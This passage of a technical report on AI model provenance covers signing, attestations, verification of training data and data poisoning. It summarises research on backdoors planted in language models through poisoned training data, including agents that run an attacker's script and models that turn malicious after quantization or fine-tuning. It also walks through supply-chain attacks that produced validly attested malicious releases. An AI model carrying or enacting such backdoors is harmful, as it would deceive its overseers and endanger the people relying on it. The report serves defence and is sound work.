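If the fine-tuning attestation is missing, the verifier can still conclude that the production model is a quantized version of `d806`, and that `a41c` came from the base model and the manuals. But nothing connects `a41c` to `d806`, so the tuned model could have started from a different base model, including one from a developer that Section 1532 bars, and could have been trained on any data. If somebody later finds false entries in the repair logs, the programme won't be able to tell whether this model was trained on them. The remaining signatures still verify, so the server will detect the gap only if its policy requires an attestation for every step.

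When a version of a training library turns out to have a flaw, the programme can also use a complete chain to search the dependencies for every model it built with that version.

The list of dependencies may be incomplete even in a valid attestation. ralphbean's *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM* quotes the rule in SLSA 1.2 that completeness is "best effort", at least through Build Level 3. If a training script downloads extra examples halfway through a run, the attestation might therefore not record them. The programme can reduce this risk by disconnecting the training machine from the network and giving it access only to the listed inputs.

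### How the attestations refer to one another

The model-signing project has not decided how a model's signature should relate to these other attestations. OpenSSF planned to work with CoSAI on embedding details such as training data sources in the OMS signature, and CoSAI's paper suggests adding a model card as a new field. In issue 586, ralphbean would instead keep every attestation independent.

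Issue 587 traces a model from signing to deployment to show how independent attestations would work. The developer signs the model and adds SLSA provenance and perhaps a bill of materials, which lists the model's components. The hub signs the files it received, a feature that Hugging Face did not offer when ralphbean wrote the proposal. A company's security team verifies all of this and adds its own result, and a quality team adds test scores. The production server then checks for the signatures it requires. Every attestation has the model's root digest as its subject, so none needs to refer to the others.

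ralphbean suggests storing the attestations in one file that grows by a line each time. A developer's signature that covered this file would not only break with each new line but also force an all-or-nothing choice on later recipients, who could not drop one attestation without losing the signature.

Software support is incomplete. OMS 1.1.1 hashes every file in the model's directory unless it is excluded, so adding a security report after signing makes verification fail. ralphbean drafted a change, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, that would skip such files by default. ralphbean also wrote code for the single growing file in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, but that change was closed without being merged. For now, the programme can keep attestations outside the model's directory.

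The root digest depends on the hashing settings, so the programme needs to use the same settings for all its attestations if the digest is to serve as a common reference. Recipients should also accept only strong algorithms, because in-toto counts two sets of digests as matching if any one digest matches. If a statement lists both MD5 and SHA-256, software that accepts MD5 could match the statement to a file with a different SHA-256 digest.

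### How strong the evidence is

An engineer can write any dataset digest into an attestation and sign it. The signature shows who made the claim, but programme staff still have to judge whether the claim is true. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What could still make it wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's word | A mistake or lie by the builder, or a stolen key | Writing it down |
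| A record from a separate build service | A dishonest administrator, an intruder in the service, or an input it did not see | Running a service that the engineers can't alter |
| A hardware-backed measurement | A key extracted from a chip, or a flaw in the measured software | Suitable chips and extra engineering |
| Recomputation | A change in a part that nobody repeated, or one small enough to pass as rounding error | Up to the full cost of the original training |

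A builder's signed claim is still useful because the signature makes it hard for the builder to deny having made the claim if it proves false. This deters suppliers who care about their reputation, but it does little against an intruder who has stolen the signing key.

A separate build service prevents engineers from writing their own record. The service logs what it fetched and ran, and signs the record with a key that the training script can't access. However, the Ultralytics attack showed that an intruder who takes over the real workflow also gets valid attestations.

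Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on the administrators. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that other software on the machine can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. On systems with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the verifier checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU.

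A launch measurement doesn't cover a dataset that the software reads after it starts. The measured program therefore has to hash its own inputs and outputs and include the digests in the signed report. Somebody also has to review the program, because the measurement doesn't show whether the code is correct.

Training a large model this way is still difficult. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available environments run on ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. Its design keeps the model's state in the protected area, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and repeats a random sample of them to catch false results. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for hardware-backed provenance, leaves training across several protected machines to future work.

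Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker, because they let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies such proofs to fine-tuning. But according to *OVIG*, current proof systems are too resource-intensive and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

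The programme can choose different evidence for each step. Repeating the quantization with the same software and settings takes little compute and should give the same root digest, so a second team can recompute it. The two training steps are much harder to repeat.

### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with fractional numbers, so the order of additions can change a total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256:

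(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Training software usually adds numbers in 32-bit precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but they still depend on the order of addition. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other, while a GPU may divide one sum among thousands of parallel units and merge their partial results in an order that depends on the chip. Changing the number of GPUs or automatically selecting the fastest algorithm can also change the order.

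Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so tiny differences grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which a one-bit change to the initial weights led to a vastly different final model. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed sets the starting values and the data order but not the order of the additions.

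If an honest repeat gives different weights, the verifier can't compare digests and has to decide how much difference to accept.

### Verifying training data from checkpoints

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the problem of proving which data produced a set of weights. It built on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for showing that someone trained a model. In the 2023 scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A government verifier that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers together, so the scheme combines three tests that need less.

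The first prevents a developer from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the digests with a random number *r*, and hashes the result to get the training seed:

seed = H(H(item 1) ‖ H(item 2) ‖ … ‖ H(item n) ‖ r)

The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item would completely change the order, which would then no longer match the checkpoints. When the maintenance programme fine-tunes a model, the initial weights come from the base model, but the seed can still set the order of the log entries.

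The second test relies on memorization. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier measures this with the loss, a score that is lower when the model predicts better:

memorization = average loss on unused text − loss on the passage

If the unused text has an average loss of 3.20 and the passage has a loss of 3.05, memorization is 0.15. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage.

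In the third test, the verifier retrains a suspicious stretch between two checkpoints and compares the result with the developer's:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the weights moved

If the weights moved about 10 units during the stretch of training and the two results are 0.3 apart, the error is 3%. The verifier sets the error limit by measuring how much the results differ when the same training is repeated honestly.

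Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They then falsified the training record in several ways:

| Falsified record | How the tests exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two training runs joined together | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data listed before it |
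| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Memorization did not rise after the listed data |
| Undeclared data added to one stretch | The weights moved unusually far, and retraining gave a different result |
| Some of the listed data left out | Too few of the sampled passages showed the expected jump |

When sampling 1% of the data, the tests other than retraining used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The memorization effect also appeared in published models with up to 1 billion weights, and it grew stronger with model size.

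The weakness most relevant to security is that the method can miss undeclared data. The memorization test can't detect such data because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Retraining can detect it, but only in the stretches of training that the verifier repeats. If a developer hides data in 9 of the 18 stretches and the verifier retrains 3 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered stretch is about 90%. If the developer alters only one, the chance falls to 17%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches, so it can't rule out a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which generates data during training.

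### Results since 2025

Later work has improved the choice of which training intervals to repeat. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning by an outside provider. The provider seals its records before the intervals are chosen, partly from signals in the run, because a provider who knew the selection in advance could train honestly only on those intervals. *OVIG* addresses a weakness in tests that summarise an interval by the distance between its end points. It also examines gradients, the directions in which the data pushes the weights.

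*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the client repeats selected blocks of training on protected hardware (a trusted execution environment). Hashes of the recorded data must match exactly, but the recomputed numbers may differ within a tolerance, so a dishonest provider could still try to hide a small change there. *Training Witnesses* aims to prove that a model did or did not use particular data, which would help a programme show that a withdrawn dataset was not used to train its model.

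The largest change is that some developers can now repeat training exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end. *OPEN-1B* points out that determinism means getting the same bits on the same machine, while an outside verifier usually has different hardware. The paper's software lets anyone use NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers to audit any step of the Open-1B model's initial training.

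*CertiSum* (November 2026) produced identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, including when the work was divided among them in different ways. It uses a 4-bit number format in which many sums are exact in any order, and switches to slower exact methods for the rest. Training was still often faster than in bfloat16.

With exact replay, a verifier can compare digests without needing a tolerance. The developer has to prepare for exact replay before training by choosing suitable software and keeping the data order and checkpoints. The maintenance programme could do this for its own two training steps, but it can't add the missing records to a base model someone else has already trained.

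### The Weight Custody Manifest

Provenance also includes location. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for controlling where a model can run. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of approved software and hardware conditions. A server requesting the key receives a single-use challenge and returns a hardware attestation tied to it. A key service checks the attestation and releases the key only if everything matches. An optional link to OMS would connect the key release to a signed model.

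The public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not test the hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). All 91 of its conformance checks pass, but they test the protocol's logic and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Even on real chips, the key service can't distinguish a genuine attestation from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted.

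The standard mainly protects developers who don't publish their weights, so it would add little for an open-weight model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, explains that the server must renew its authorisation regularly, and must stop serving and erase the key if it doesn't. A programme that licenses a closed model for use on an isolated network would therefore need its own key service, or the maintenance crews could lose the model when the authorisation lapsed.

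## Poisoning that happens before the signature

Suppose an intruder learns the password of a mechanic who is allowed to edit the repair logs. Events could then run like this:

1. In January the intruder starts adding log entries that give the wrong torque for one bolt whenever they mention a particular tool number.
2. In March the engineers freeze the logs, review a sample of the entries, and hash and sign the snapshot.
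3. In April they fine-tune the maintenance model on the snapshot, and it learns the wrong torque along with everything else.
4. They hash and sign the new weights the same evening.
5. From then on, every server checks the weights each time it loads them, and every check passes.

The checks pass because verification only compares two digests:

H(weights on the server) = H(weights when signed)

The signed weights and the weights being verified both contain the wrong torque, so a stronger hash function or a post-quantum signature would give the same result. A complete chain of attestations would also verify, because the model did come from the signed snapshot. The programme would satisfy SI-7 too, since nobody changed the files after the engineers signed them.

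Signing earlier helps only against tampering that happens after the signature. The programme could have mechanics sign each log entry as they write it, but an intruder with a mechanic's account might be able to sign entries too.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

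The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They normally used about 20 training tokens per weight, but also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They trained every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

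The researchers then gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

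420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model, about 22 times as large. Yet charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show a smaller effect in that model than in the larger ones.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the maintenance programme's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Adding another year of honest repair logs might therefore do little to weaken the effect of the intruder's entries.

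The 250-document result has limits. The backdoor produced gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour that users would notice at once, and the researchers did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all.

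*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how hard that is for someone who posts comments on web pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments planted on the 3.4% of pages with comment sections, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers also tested having a developer use software to rewrite the training text. This removed the gibberish type of poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language. The documents in the 250-document study would therefore be easier to remove than plausible false claims.

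### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent type a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The trigger is a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's own machines.

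The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The figures for about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text, are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | Prompts that produced the command |
|---|---|---|
| File path | About 500,000 | 92.7% |
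| File path | 250 | 0% |
| Rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% |

These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish study. That much text reliably produced gibberish but triggered the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts. Therefore, 250 documents is not a general threshold. The amount an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. For the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-weight model, it lies somewhere between 250 and 500,000 documents, a range the researchers did not explore.

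Ordinary acceptance tests would have missed this backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's performance on clean text worsens as a power of the corrupted share of its training data. A programme could measure this performance to detect widespread corruption, but a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would barely affect it.

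Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. In the study of web comments, the planted text made models favour one company over another, and larger models lost more of this bias in later training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The two studies used different behaviours and training methods, so neither settles the question for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

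### Reviewing data before signing it

The programme's best chance to catch poisoned data is before it signs the snapshot, but reviewers may not recognise the harmful entries. Hu and colleagues tested both fake conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger and ordinary prose that states this behaviour as a fact, such as a note about a software change. The prose would be harder to filter out, and it worked on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

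Clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples. These sets failed to create a backdoor alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples help the model learn which feature is the trigger. In the repair logs, clean entries without the tool number would help the model associate the wrong torque with that number. A reviewer who judges entries one at a time could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

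The programme should also test what the model has learned. Engineers could ask it for the torque of every bolt in several wordings, with and without the tool numbers that appear in the logs, and compare the answers with the printed manuals. This would probably expose the intruder's change, but only because the engineers know the right answers and can guess what a trigger might look like. To limit the damage from a backdoor they miss, they should also configure the server to block the model from running commands, which it does not need to do to search repair manuals.

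### Harmless when signed, harmful after conversion

Some backdoors stay inactive in the files the developer signs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes released models that seem harmless at full precision and turn malicious only after someone quantizes them. An attacker can choose the original weights so that rounding them changes the model's behaviour. In the attacks *ReQOR* (2026) considers, the quantized model inserts the attacker's content into its answers, refuses harmless requests, or obeys harmful requests that the original refused.

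A signature on the full-precision model therefore does not show that the quantized copy is safe, even if the conversion was done honestly. If the maintenance programme's second team repeats the quantization and gets the same root digest, it has shown that nobody tampered with the conversion, but both teams would still have a malicious model.

The programme should run its acceptance tests on the quantized model that the crews will use. It can also run the same questions through the quantized and full-precision models and investigate large differences in their answers. *ReQOR* also uses the full-precision model as a reference, but to repair the quantized one.

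Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists research by Gloaguen and others on released models whose backdoors emerge only after a user fine-tunes them. The base model could pass every test on arrival, then become harmful when the programme fine-tunes it on clean manuals.

### The Ultralytics attack

The attack on Ultralytics, which publishes a Python library for its YOLO image-recognition models, followed the same order of events. In December 2024, attackers added code that downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a program loaded one of these models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the code was in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's public source repository.

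The attackers had tampered with the build cache, a store of files that automated builds reuse, and so got their code into validly attested releases from the project's own workflow. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on 4 December and stayed available for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed the next day and was available for an hour.

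On 7 December the attackers uploaded the two versions without attestations, using an access token that the project had never revoked. The source repository showed no matching activity.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations showed the first releases had come through the workflow, so investigators needed to look only in the source code and the build process. They later traced the attack to the cache.

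An installer that required attestations would have blocked the second batch but accepted the first. To detect the first batch, someone would have had to rebuild the package from the public source on a clean machine and compare the results. That is practical for most software, but few developers can repeat a model's training exactly.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance in 2026

Attackers used similar methods several times in 2026, mostly against npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that this took six minutes and that an outside researcher spotted the packages within 20 minutes.

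The attacker got one of TanStack's automated workflows to run code from an outside contribution, and that code poisoned a shared build cache. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the malicious code read the workflow's login token from memory and used it to sign through Sigstore. SLSA (2026) notes that the attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a recipient checking for the expected builder would have accepted them. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

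SLSA grades build systems by level. npm's provenance meets Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing secrets, which would have stopped this method. The two workflow runs that published the packages also failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the packages within minutes.

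The maintenance programme can apply the same precautions to its training service. Training jobs should not share a writable cache or have access to the login token, and somebody should investigate any weights that come from a failed run.

On 1 June, attackers used a compromised GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they put a fake release workflow on temporary branches and never touched the protected main branch. The packages had valid SLSA provenance, but such provenance normally records the branch, so a recipient who accepted releases only from the main branch could probably have rejected them. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) adds that the company released no version of the affected web console during the attack.

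Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026) describes another case in September in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

All of these cases involved software packages, so they aren't evidence that anyone has distributed poisoned weights this way. But a developer who trains and signs models in an automated workflow is exposed to the same method.

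### What signing still contributes

Signing narrows the period in which somebody could have tampered with the model unnoticed. Suppose engineers sign the weights in April, and in November a mechanic reports that the model gave the wrong torque. Without the signature, investigators would have to consider every machine that has held the weights since April. If the weights still match the signature, and the signing key is secure, the fault was already there when the engineers signed.

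The signature also shows whom to question first. That person may have done nothing wrong, as in the repair log example, but can explain which data the team used and who reviewed it.

Once staff know that a model is bad, its digest helps them find every identical copy, whatever the filename, and servers can refuse to load it. Provenance records help staff find models made from it. Nesbitt describes GUAC, a tool that combines attestations and component lists into a graph that users can search when they learn of a flaw.

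Signed snapshots also preserve evidence. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Defenders benefit from this only if they keep the data. If the programme had corrected its logs and discarded the March snapshot, nobody could tell which false entries the model had learned from or whether they came from one account. With the snapshot, the engineers can remove those entries, retrain the model and test whether the fault has gone.

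A chain of attestations can also catch some tampering that happens before the final signature. In the xz attack, discovered in 2024, a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in the release archive of a widely used compression tool, but not in its source repository. Nesbitt points out that a rule requiring the archive's contents to match the published source would have exposed the difference.

### When people mistake a signature for a safety finding

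These benefits depend on people understanding what a valid signature means, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Pearcy (2025) notes in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that malicious libraries in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. The example is sound, although Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner and so has an interest in recommending scans alongside signatures.

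Even specialists can misdescribe these attacks. Ultralytics's chief executive said the attack on the company had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", according to the security company Socket. William Woodruff, whose company had helped build the signing system, replied that the malicious packages had valid attestations and blamed the project's build process. After the TanStack attack, several reports said the packages had Level 3 attestations, although the build service did not meet that level.

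The maintenance programme's authorising official may see "model verified" in a report and assume that somebody has examined the model's behaviour. The report should instead give the signer, signing date and root digest, and separately list the tests the team ran on the model with that digest. If nobody has tested for backdoors, the report should state that too. Even a clean test result is limited evidence, because cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors can escape every efficient test.

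Leaving models unsigned would not solve this problem. The official would know no more about the model's behaviour, and the programme would find it harder to show that the files in use are the ones it tested. Clearer reports would address the misunderstanding, and the programme could still use signatures to show that the files match.

### Threats and checks

The table assumes that the programme gets its reference digests from a trusted source, checks for the expected signer, and requires a provenance record for every step.

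| Threat | Hashing | Signing | Provenance records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage or tampering after signing | Detects it | Detects it | Help show where it happened |
| Replacement with an older signed version | Detects it if the programme has pinned the current digest | Does not detect it | Can show that the version is old |
| A web address that returns different content later | Detects it if the curator published a digest for each item | Does not detect it if the signature covers only the addresses | Can show when somebody downloaded the content |
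| False or poisoned data added before the snapshot | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Do not detect it, but help find affected models |
| Weights swapped between training and signing | Detects it if the training service recorded a digest | Does not detect it | Detect it if the service recorded its output |
| Stolen signing key or login | Detects a replacement for a pinned file, but not a bad new release | Does not detect it | May detect it, if the thief can't produce the other records |
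| Hijacked build or training workflow | Does not detect it in a new release | Does not detect it | May show an unusual branch or a failed run |
| Undeclared training data | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | May reveal it if somebody repeats the training |
| Backdoor activated by quantization or fine-tuning | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Identify the earlier version to compare with |
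| Weights altered in memory | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Do not detect it |
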